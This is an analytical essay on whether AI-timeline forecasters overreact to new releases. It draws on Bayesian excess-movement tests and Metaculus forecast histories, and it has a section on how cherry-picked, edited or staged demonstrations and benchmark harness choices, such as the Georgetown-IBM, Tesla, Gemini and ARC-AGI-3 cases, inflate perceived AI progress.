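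For example, someone about to see two fair coins tossed gives two heads a 25% chance. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, she goes to 50%, then to zero or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

Now take a forecaster whose probability of short timelines goes 0.30, 0.55, 0.35, 0.60, 0.40 as releases and disappointments alternate.

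| Step | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.0625 | −0.0375 | 0.100 |
| 0.55 to 0.35 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0.020 |
| 0.35 to 0.60 | 0.0625 | −0.0125 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 to 0.40 | 0.0400 | 0.0000 | 0.040 |
| Total | 0.205 | −0.030 | 0.235 |

She has changed her mind four times and moved by 0.205, but her uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.24, so her excess movement is 0.235.

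That much movement proves very little about whether a forecaster is coherent. A coherent forecaster who starts at 0.30 will move by 0.21 on average by the time she learns the answer, and some will move much more because the evidence happened to point one way and then the other. The average implies only that movement will reach 4.2 (0.21 ÷ 0.05) at most 5% of the time. Even if the forecaster in the table finishes by going from 0.40 to 1, her total will be only 0.565. The limit of 4.2 is crude. For a forecaster who starts at 0.50, Augenblick and Rabin reduced the equivalent figure from 5 to 2.69, and their calculations suggest that the exact figure is about 1.31. It would still take about 25 swings like those in the table to reach 1.31.

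The test therefore needs many series. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the ordinary statistical version only when the total movement across the series is at least 3, which would take about fifteen series like this one. They also found that random error in the reported numbers, which could produce false positives, always adds movement, but not much. In one simulation, reports that mostly fell within five points of the true belief produced 2% too much movement, and reports within ten points produced 8%.

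The test also can't detect a wrong starting belief if the forecaster then updates properly, or bad updating from exactly 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero. It doesn't apply directly to a series of dates either. Augenblick and Rabin showed that, without information about how widely a forecaster thinks the outcome could vary, any series of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for some coherent forecaster. The median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland publish have the same problem.

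### Who overreacts, and to what

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The estimates moved 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Reporting error could explain this only if it had a standard deviation of 13 points at a belief of 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin thought implausible. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made more estimates than average. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made them less careful. On the betting exchange Betfair, where people have money at stake, the odds on 286,257 sporting events moved only about 5% too much.

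Excess movement can arise in two ways. A forecaster can give the new evidence too much weight, or she can let the old evidence fade. Augenblick and Rabin represent both with exponents:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

A coherent forecaster has α = 1 and β = 1. Suppose again that a release should move her forecast from 20% to 24%. With β = 2, she counts the release twice and reaches 29%. With α = 0.5, she keeps only part of what she knew before and reaches 39%, and most of that rise would have happened without the release. The recency effect could work through either exponent. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the fading of old evidence caused much more excess movement than the overcounting of new evidence. An α of 0.85 produced 66% too much movement, while a β of 1.15 produced 16%.

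Whether people overreact to new evidence depends on how strong it is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards at random. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades, in proportions that the participants knew. They saw one card and estimated the probability of each deck. When the decks were almost alike, so that the card was weak evidence, participants moved their estimates too far, treating the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was. When the decks were very different, they didn't move their estimates far enough. Overreaction gave way to underreaction where the card had a 64% chance of pointing to the right deck, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Earlier experiments had mostly used stronger evidence than that, which may be why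 psychologists had thought that people generally underreact.

Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to these answers. Write S for the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On average, people behaved as if S were

0.88 × S^0.76

If the formula holds for AI news, the release with a ratio of 1.29 would move the forecaster from 20% to 25% when 24% is correct, which is a negligible error. Ten minor items with a ratio of 1.1 each, arriving one at a time, would move her from 20% to 52%, when she should be at 39%. One very strong item, with a ratio of 10, would move her only to 57%, when she should be at 71%. These figures are extrapolated from a card game in which people started at 50%. Participants who saw several cards at once also paid too little attention to how many there were, so the effect of the minor items may be smaller. Still, someone who follows AI news daily sees many weak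 signals and very few strong ones.

Betting and financial markets follow the same pattern. News today usually reveals little about an event months away and a lot about one due tomorrow, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the evidence. They analysed more than 5 million sports bets and 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little, or about the right amount, when it was close, with the change coming about two weeks before the options expired. Option prices also depend on how much investors dislike risk, which could make them move even when beliefs don't. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, calculated how much extra movement this could explain and found that option prices routinely moved more than that. Most forecasts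 of general AI concern events years away, so they should be especially prone to excess movement.

Groups can err in the opposite direction from their members. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) compared revisions to professional forecasts of 16 economic variables, such as growth and interest rates, with the errors that remained after each revision. Forecasters who revise upwards are underreacting if their new forecasts still tend to be too low, and overreacting if they tend to be too high. For most variables, individual forecasters overreacted, but the consensus, the average of their forecasts, underreacted.

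Individual forecasters can overreact while their average forecast underreacts, because they see different evidence. Suppose that growth will be one point above its usual rate and that each of many forecasters has a separate clue, unreliable but right on average. If each clue justifies a revision of only a fifth of its size and everyone revises by two fifths, every forecaster overreacts. Yet the average forecast rises by only 0.4 points, when the clues together would justify a rise of nearly one point. Anyone who looks only at the consensus will therefore think that individual forecasters are more cautious than they are. Bordalo and colleagues considered other explanations, including overconfidence and forecasters who use too simple a model of the economy, and argued that their own fitted the data better.

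Nearly every forecaster hears of a famous AI release in the same week. If they all overreact to it, their errors don't cancel out, and the average forecast will move too far as well. The average forecast is more likely to move too little when the evidence is scattered, for example when one forecaster has tested a model on legal work, another has read a paper on training costs, and neither knows what the other has learned.

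## How AI timeline forecasts moved after major releases

If forecasters overreact to famous releases, a public record of their forecasts should show it. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later, has such a record going back to 2020. For each question, the site publishes a community median, the middle forecast when recent entries are given more weight than old ones.

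Two Metaculus questions ask when general AI will arrive. Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a "weakly general" system must do things a typical college graduate finds easy, such as solving the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam from a picture. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question, about the first "general" system, adds expert knowledge in many fields, the ability to assemble a car from instructions, and a two-hour conversation with someone trying to expose it as a machine. Both questions require a single system to meet all the criteria.

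The table below gives the medians around the best-known releases. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) recorded both medians a month before ChatGPT came out, and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) recorded them ten days after GPT-4. Two later figures come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a podcast episode from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Three of the early values are approximate because commenters read them off the site's chart, and the late-2024 dates are estimates based on the number of forecasters.

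| Date | Latest major event | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Before GPT-3 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | GPT-3 | 2032 | | Chart readers |
| October 2021 | No successor to GPT-3 yet | 2047 | | Chart readers |
| Early spring 2022 | Before most of the spring's releases | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Later that spring | PaLM and other Google models | 2036 | | Chart readers |
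| 31 October 2022 | A month before ChatGPT | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Mid-2025 | About 2033 | Leong |
| Spring 2023 | GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Late 2024 | o1 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| Around the start of 2025 | o3 | May 2027 | July 2031 | Metaculus; 80,000 Hours |
| 18 July 2025 | Before GPT-5 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
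| 30 October 2025 | GPT-5 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | November 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 20 June 2026 | Claude Mythos | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | Later 2026 models | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

### Which jumps lasted

A jump in a forecast is more likely to have been justified if it lasts than if it reverses, because a coherent forecaster does not expect to undo a revision later. A single reversal is weak evidence that the jump was unjustified, because later news can push even a good forecast the other way.

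The shift after GPT-3 was the largest and the shortest-lived. The median forecast for weakly general AI fell from 2050 to 2032 within months, then rose back to 2047 by October 2021. Only about 20 people had entered forecasts at the beginning, so a few new entries could have moved the median by years. The 2047 forecast now looks worse than the 2032 one, since the median as of October 2026 is September 2027.

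Most of the shortening in timelines happened before ChatGPT's release. Between spring and October 2022, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved about 14 years earlier, and the median for general AI about 17. Over the next six months, which included the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4, they moved earlier by roughly another two and eight years, respectively. By late 2024, the median for weakly general AI had moved later again, reversing nearly all of the shift from those six months, while the median for general AI had moved only nine months later.

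After OpenAI released o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI became a year earlier, July 2031. By January 2026 it had moved back to November 2033, later than it was before the models came out.

80,000 Hours gives reasons for that reversal. Models trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, got much better at mathematics but couldn't reliably book a flight. Many people had hoped the training would also make them good at messy tasks. Analysts also concluded that over two-thirds of the improvement came from using more computation for each answer, which companies couldn't keep increasing at the same rate without far more chips. So the forecasters did have new evidence, although according to a guess in the episode's February 2026 update, opinion had overshot during 2025 and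 was overshooting again in the opposite direction.

GPT-5 barely moved the forecasts. At the end of August 2025, the Metaculus median date for weakly general AI was only two weeks earlier than it had been three weeks before the release. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that the public saw GPT-5 as a massive flop even though it was in line with the existing trend, and that opinion had become gloomy by October. Metaculus forecasters seem to have shared neither the excitement before the release nor the immediate disappointment after it.

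Between July and October 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved earlier by almost a year, and the one for general AI by about two years. It is too soon to know whether these shifts will last. Because the two readings are three months apart, nobody can attribute the shifts to a particular release.

### Medians that move because time passes

The weakly general median moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026. This could reflect growing pessimism, but a median also moves later as months pass without the event. Each such month rules out some of the dates a forecaster had thought possible and leaves the remaining probability on later dates.

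The size of this effect can be estimated from the August 2025 forecasts, which put a 25% chance on arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between consecutive dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. If no qualifying system had appeared by then, the midpoint of the remaining probability was July 2029, more than two years after the original median. The actual median moved only to August 2028, so the forecasters may have come to expect faster progress even though their median moved later.

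The estimate is rough, partly because some people may have thought that a qualifying system already existed but hadn't been formally tested, in which case the passage of time wouldn't reduce their probability. Passing time has less effect on the harder question. In October 2025 forecasters gave general AI only a 25% chance of arriving before October 2028, so a year of waiting ruled out very little. This helps explain why the two medians moved in opposite directions in the first half of 2026, and it makes the general AI median the better guide to whether people changed their minds.

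### Spring 2022

In spring 2022 the median forecast for weakly general AI fell from about 2042 to 2036 within weeks, including a drop from 2043 to 2039 in one week. Google had published several impressive papers, among them one on PaLM, a very large language model. A commenter noticed that about 60 people had joined the question over a few days, increasing the number of forecasters by about 20%. By another count, the number rose from 284 to 354 in a month.

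The median forecast can move when new people join a survey, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 300 forecasters have a median of 2042, and 40% of them (120 people) expect the system by 2038. If 60 newcomers all choose dates before 2038, then half of the 360 forecasts are for 2038 or earlier, and the median drops to 2038.

Recency weighting makes the drop larger. A rule of thumb among Metaculus users was that about √n new entries are enough to change the median substantially when n people have forecast. With 298 forecasters, that is 17 or 18 entries. One formula that behaves this way gives the forecast in position i, counting from the oldest, a weight of

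weight ∝ e^√i

Under this formula, the newest 18 of 298 forecasts carry 43% of the total weight. In the example with 60 newcomers, they carry about 83%. If they all said 2030, the community median would be 2030, even though five out of six forecasters still expected a much later date.

The weighting can also make the median jump when nobody new joins. People who find a paper alarming are likely to revise their forecasts that day, while those who find it unimpressive have no reason to log in, so their forecasts age and lose weight. The median can then move toward the revised forecasts even if the group's average opinion has hardly changed.

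Some individuals did make large revisions, and these were not necessarily unreasonable. One forecaster had doubted that anybody would bother to combine language tasks and video games in a single system, as the question requires. In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single model that did both, and he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. Eight years is a large change for one paper, but Gato removed his main doubt. It was weaker evidence about how soon machines would match people in general. He also said that he deferred somewhat to the community forecast. If many forecasters do that, a few early revisions can lead others to revise with no new evidence except the median itself.

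The fall lasted, and the median for weakly general AI had reached 2028 by the end of October. A brief panic is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a change in who was forecasting could still account for the fall. If the original forecasters never came back to update, the newcomers would keep their influence on the median indefinitely. Separating the explanations would require comparing the median of people who forecast both before and after the papers with the median of people who joined in between.

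Even the start of the shift is hard to date. Commenters on Leong's post plotted the general AI forecasts and found that they had drifted later through 2021, then began moving sharply earlier at about the end of the year, before the papers that supposedly caused the change. One commenter fitted a straight line to the whole series and found the predicted date moving 5.5 years earlier each year, which implied general AI by 9 October 2025. A line through the forecasts from 2022 onwards moved 16 years earlier each year and implied 31 October 2023. Another commenter saw one steep revision in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat line, and warned that the conclusion can depend on the choice of model.

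Predicting no change in the general AI median has been the most accurate approach. Every reading in the table since spring 2023 falls between late 2030 and late 2033. Anyone who extrapolated the rapid fall of 2022 gave too much weight to what was then the most recent trend.

### What other groups said

On the day in October 2022 when Metaculus had medians of 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI, a four-month tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute was ending. Its 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave a median of 2060 for a system that, by Hadshar's comparison, was harder to build than the first and easier than the second. The tournament's experts gave 2046. The superforecasters and the Metaculus forecasters had access to the same public evidence, so the difference of 20 years or more between them must reflect who they were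 and how they reasoned. Replacing a modest share of one group with members of the other could move a median further than most releases have.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as who answers it. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that general AI existed. In a questionnaire after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that general AI would exist by 2070. The questionnaire defined general AI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound economic change. The second estimate was lower even though it allowed 20 more years and ChatGPT came out while people were filling in the questionnaire. Respondents also received no rewards for accuracy and did not work in teams, so they may have thought less about their answers.

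The Metaculus questions have a similar problem. In October 2026, the median forecast on a third question was a gap of 28.1 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the third question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Still, one person with consistent views would be unlikely to hold all three forecasts.

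In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel when AI would outperform the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), reports a median of 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. That is earlier than the superforecasters' 2060 and later than the 2022 experts' 2046, but the definition and the panel both changed, so the three dates don't show a trend.

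Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, are easier to compare because they repeat a question. They ask researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT. The 13-year shift could be a reaction to a famous product, but it could equally be a late adjustment to progress between 2016 and 2022, when the median barely moved.

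The researchers' forecasts for particular tasks had been better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* notes that the 352 experts in the 2016 survey expected AI to write high school history essays by about 2023, which few journalists or teachers would have predicted. Among the forecasts the experts were most sure of, the essay finds one mistake, that AI would beat people at the game *Angry Birds*. Its assessment of the 2022 survey is much less favorable.

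### Forecasters who publish their revisions

Following one person over time avoids the problem of changing membership in a group of forecasters, and it also shows that some revisions have little to do with events. Part of the later shift in dates from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, came from correcting its model. According to 80,000 Hours, the model originally left out the fact that improvements to AI become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Including it pushed the dates back by one to two years.

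The group's April 2026 update, as Lee summarises it, gives 2028 as Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a system that can replace the people who write code at an AI company. He expects this to come before general AI, for which his median is December 2030, so the two dates aren't comparable. A reader who saw both dates without the definitions might think his forecast had moved by years.

In January 2026 Wiblin said he would be shocked if companies fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible from 2029 or 2030. In July he moved every category about a year earlier. He counted five developments in favour of an earlier date, including useful AI agents arriving about a year sooner than he might have guessed and company revenue growing faster than almost anyone expected. He counted one against, which was that AI was still bad at messy real-world work.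 He treated a celebrated mathematical proof by an OpenAI model as ambiguous evidence.

He also withdrew most of his January argument that progress would slow because models needed ever more computing power for each answer. Redwood Research then found that, on one set of software tasks, AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of a person's because the tasks had grown along with the computing bill. One reason for the longer timelines of 2025 was therefore weaker than it had seemed. The July 2031 forecast made after o3 is closer to the October 2026 median than the more cautious forecast that replaced it.

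Wiblin revised his estimate by one year, which is small next to the change in mood he describes. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they would take a decade to work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote of an earthquake in his profession. Wiblin's estimate probably moved less than the mood around him because he wrote down what had changed, item by item.

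### Were the jumps late corrections?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores 18 months of forecasts and finds that AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd also underestimated progress. Critics accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, but the numbers he gave for the end of 2026 turned out too low.

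If this is right, many of the jumps after releases were people catching up. A forecaster who starts with a date that is far too late has to keep moving it earlier, and each revision will come after some release. She can seem to be overreacting to releases when her mistake was the first date. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who works for the US government, wrote in March 2026 that the world was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines. He now considered one to four years consistent with existing trends.

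So far, people can score only forecasts about tests and revenue, and an early success on a test doesn't prove that a forecast of general AI was too late. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI is decades away. They disagree largely about how well test results measure progress towards human-level AI, so the same score can reasonably change one's forecast and not the other's. Wiblin describes a San Francisco shop with an AI manager, where the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Results like that support Erdil's caution even if AI reaches test scores earlier than forecast.

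The second reason is that the people who moved most weren't always the people who had been wrong. 80,000 Hours cites a study of forecasts that people with fairly short timelines made at the start of 2025. On average, they were about right on test scores but expected the leading companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, when the real figure was about $30 billion. They had no need to correct their view of AI's abilities during 2025, yet opinion among people like them swung towards long timelines and back. Late correction explains the large shift of 2022 and 2023 better than it explains the swings of 2025.

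### What a test for overreaction would need

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares the movement in a probability with the forecaster's gain in certainty. It doesn't work on dates, but a crude version can use the chance that weakly general AI will arrive before 2030. This can be estimated from the published quartiles, again assuming that probability is spread evenly between them. The chance is 62%, 62% and 68% in the three late-2024 readings, 72% in both July and August 2025, 60% in June 2026 and about 76% in October 2026.

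The squared changes in this series add up to about 0.045, while uncertainty fell by about 0.053, so the forecasts moved slightly less than a coherent forecaster's would on average. The median date still moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026, then about nine months earlier by October, because a median tends to move a lot when most of the probability is in the near term.

Seven readings prove little, because they miss any rise and fall between them and begin after the big jumps of 2020 to 2023. The crowd also changes over time, and its median can stay steady while its members overreact in opposite directions. A proper test would ask the same people, at regular intervals, for the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date, and would record when they considered the news and decided not to change their forecasts. The data on named forecasters are much more limited. FutureSearch's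 *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the medians of more than a dozen of them at no more than four points between 2023 and April 2026, which gives at most three revisions each.

Forecasters all hear about the same releases, so 1,800 of them answering one question provide little more independent evidence than one forecaster would. To reach the total movement that Augenblick and Rabin recommend, a test would need at least a dozen questions whose answers don't depend on one another.

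Questions that resolve within a year are the most promising because they produce both an answer and a record of how forecasts moved. In October 2026, 755 people on Metaculus were forecasting the best score on one reasoning test before 2027. *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own predictions. Lee counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses among last year's ten predictions. The last of this year's nine is "AGI 2027". It doesn't define AGI, and Lee doubts that anyone will be able to grade it.

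## Selected, edited and staged demonstrations

Many people change their minds about AI after watching a video of a newly released system or seeing its headline score, without ever using it. The company that made the system usually chose both the video and the score. Even an entirely genuine video can mislead, because viewers don't know how many attempts the company filmed.

### The best of twenty takes

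Suppose a robot manages to fold a shirt in 10% of its attempts, and its makers film 20 of them. If the attempts are independent, all 20 will fail with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance of at least one good take is therefore

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

and viewers see only that take. For a system that succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Makers who want to be 95% sure of a good take need roughly 3 ÷ p attempts, which is about 30 for this robot and 300 for one that succeeds 1% of the time.

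Splicing takes together makes a weak system look stronger. If a robot has a 10% chance of completing each of five chores and its makers film 20 attempts at each, they have a 52% chance of getting a film in which it does all five. Its chance of doing all five in a row on one live try is one in 100,000.

How much a clip of a robot folding a shirt should move a viewer depends on the takes she didn't see. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the robot succeeds 90% of the time and that it succeeds 10% of the time. If the makers filmed one attempt and would have published it whatever happened, a success is nine times as probable from the reliable robot, and she should go from 50% to 90% confidence that it is reliable. If she knows the clip is the best of 20 attempts, a success is only about 1.14 times as probable from the reliable robot, and she should go to 53%. If she can't tell from the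 clip how it was filmed and thinks the two ways equally likely, she should go to 66%. Months later she may remember the folded shirt, but she can't recall failed attempts she never saw.

Selecting the best take is one of several ways to make a system look better than it is, and it makes viewers overestimate how reliably the system works. Editing a real attempt, for instance by cutting out the pauses, usually makes the system look faster or easier to use. Makers can also script a demonstration by choosing the inputs in advance and building the system to handle them, which hides how few inputs it can handle. If a person does some of the work that viewers credit to the machine, such as moving a humanoid robot's arms by remote control, the demonstration can suggest an ability that the machine doesn't have at all.

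### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed the sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The story made the front page of the *New York Times*.

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a translation system with a vocabulary of 250 items (word stems and endings) and six rules. Each item had one or two English equivalents and three codes, and the rules used the codes of neighbouring items to choose an equivalent or to swap the order of two words. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal", and the machine chose between them based on the ending that followed.

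The linguists had picked just over 60 sentences beforehand. All were statements without negatives or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most concerned organic chemistry, and with a larger dictionary the rules could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. About 20 were on subjects such as law and military affairs. These impressed the journalists most, but Hutchins concludes that the linguists had written dictionary entries and codes specially for them. Members of the Georgetown group later denied any deception, and the program did run and produce the translations.

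Newspapers reported how small the system was. They also quoted Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, as saying that machine translation might be achieved in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years". Georgetown did not receive a research grant until June 1956. Its researchers examined the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

By the mid-1960s, the American agencies funding machine translation were disappointed enough to set up a committee, ALPAC, to investigate. *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter in the committee's 1966 National Academies report, describes Georgetown's attempt to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work. People had to correct the output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. In a test with physics texts, people who read uncorrected machine translations were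 21% slower and understood 29% less than people who read human translations.

The committee then printed sentences from 1954 after samples of recent output and observed, correctly, that the old ones were more readable. But the linguists had chosen the old sentences to suit the machine, whereas the new samples came from a Russian article on space biology. Hutchins calls this comparison ALPAC's mistake. It made ten years of work on a much harder problem look like a decline. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and presented machine translation to the public as hopeless. The 1954 demonstration, which had inflated expectations, thus helped bring about the field's neglect 12 years later.

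Machine translation did eventually work. In 1954, one newspaper reported that the machine would someday translate a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework. Free software can now translate sentences like that, but it arrived decades after the date Dostert gave.

### Tesla's drive and Google's duck

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving itself through Californian streets. Text in the video said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Years later Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, described the filming under oath in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, he said the car had followed a predetermined route with the help of 3D mapping and drivers had taken control during test runs. A test car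 hit a fence while the team was trying to show the car parking with nobody in it. Asked whether the video showed what cars on sale at the time could do, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said the aim had been to portray what Tesla could build.

Fortune (2023) dates his testimony to July 2022 and points out that neither Tesla nor Musk had ever publicly mentioned the failed runs. The *New York Times* had reported the crash and the mapping in 2021, citing anonymous sources. Viewers therefore did not learn of the failures for about five years, and without a count of the runs they still couldn't work out how often the system succeeded.

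A regulator eventually ruled against Tesla's marketing, though over its wording and not the video. From May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips that required no action from the driver. In December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the two names were misleading and unlawful (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge placed "Autopilot" in an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). Tesla argued that the department had known about both names for years. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing. It dropped the suspension after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot"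 in its marketing in the state and added the word "supervised" to Full Self-Driving (Condon, *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state*, 2026).

Google's December 2023 video of its new Gemini model is mainly an example of editing. The model seemed to watch a person's hands and answer spoken questions immediately. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* explains that it had received still images and typed prompts. In one scene the person squeezes a rubber duck and the model works out what it is made of, but one of the prompts had mentioned that the duck squeaked. In a scene with a ball hidden under one of three cups, Google had told the model where the ball started and shown it pictures of each swap. In another, the model seems to invent a guessing game with a map, but the real prompt had described the game and included examples of right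 and wrong answers.

A Google vice president said the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real (Fortune, 2023). The responses may well have been, but the video also appeared to show a model following live video and speech, and no such model was used. The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, opened an inquiry, and Google agreed to unlist the video. This removed it from search results, but people could still watch it alongside the blog post that explained how Google had made it. The watchdog never judged whether the video was misleading (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024).

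Within two years, both Google and OpenAI were offering assistants that could talk about what a phone's camera showed. But in December 2025, nine years after Tesla's video, the California department stated that cars with the features it had examined still could not operate as autonomous vehicles. A staged demonstration shows what its makers hope to build, and they sometimes succeed, but it gives forecasters little evidence of how long that will take.

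### Two scores on the same day

A test score can depend on the set-up as much as a video does. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. The score depends on how few moves the system needs compared with people, not simply on the share of games won. On launch day ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both the 99.9% score and a second score of 62.7%.

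ARC Prize had run the model in two harnesses, a harness being the software around a model that determines, among other things, what it remembers from one move to the next. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, used features that OpenAI had designed for its models. It kept Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

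| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the best of six results in its column, which average 98.3%, so picking the best added only 1.6 points. Nearly all of the difference came from the harness. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than its best result in the standard harness.

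Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness so that it can compare models from different companies under the same conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published that July, had argued that this harness understated the performance of the company's models by discarding their reasoning after every move, which forced them to work out each game afresh. With OpenAI's own settings, which its products also use, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. (OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on them.) The 99.9% shows what a developer can get out of Astra. Measuring how much better Astra is than Sol requires scores from the same harness, which are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

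The widely shared comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% made a 55-point gain look like a 92-point one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage printed the comparison without mentioning the harness. Readers misled by the headline overestimated the gain, but it was still enormous. ARC Prize called the result major progress but declined to call Astra general AI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

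Choosing the best of several runs can also inflate a score. OpenAI told reporters that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. If repeated runs scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. In 2025, critics accused Meta of a related practice, publishing results for its Llama 4 model from an internal version that the public couldn't use.

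### Whether disclosure helps

In three of these cases, an accurate account was available from the start. Newspapers in 1954 printed the size of the vocabulary, and ARC Prize put both of Astra's scores in one table. Google's video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the video's description added that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the outputs, and it linked to further explanation, but viewers had to click "more" to read it. The exaggerated impression spread anyway. Similarly, in Tversky and Kahneman's example, a film about an accidental nuclear war could make such a war seem likelier even to people who knew the film was fiction.

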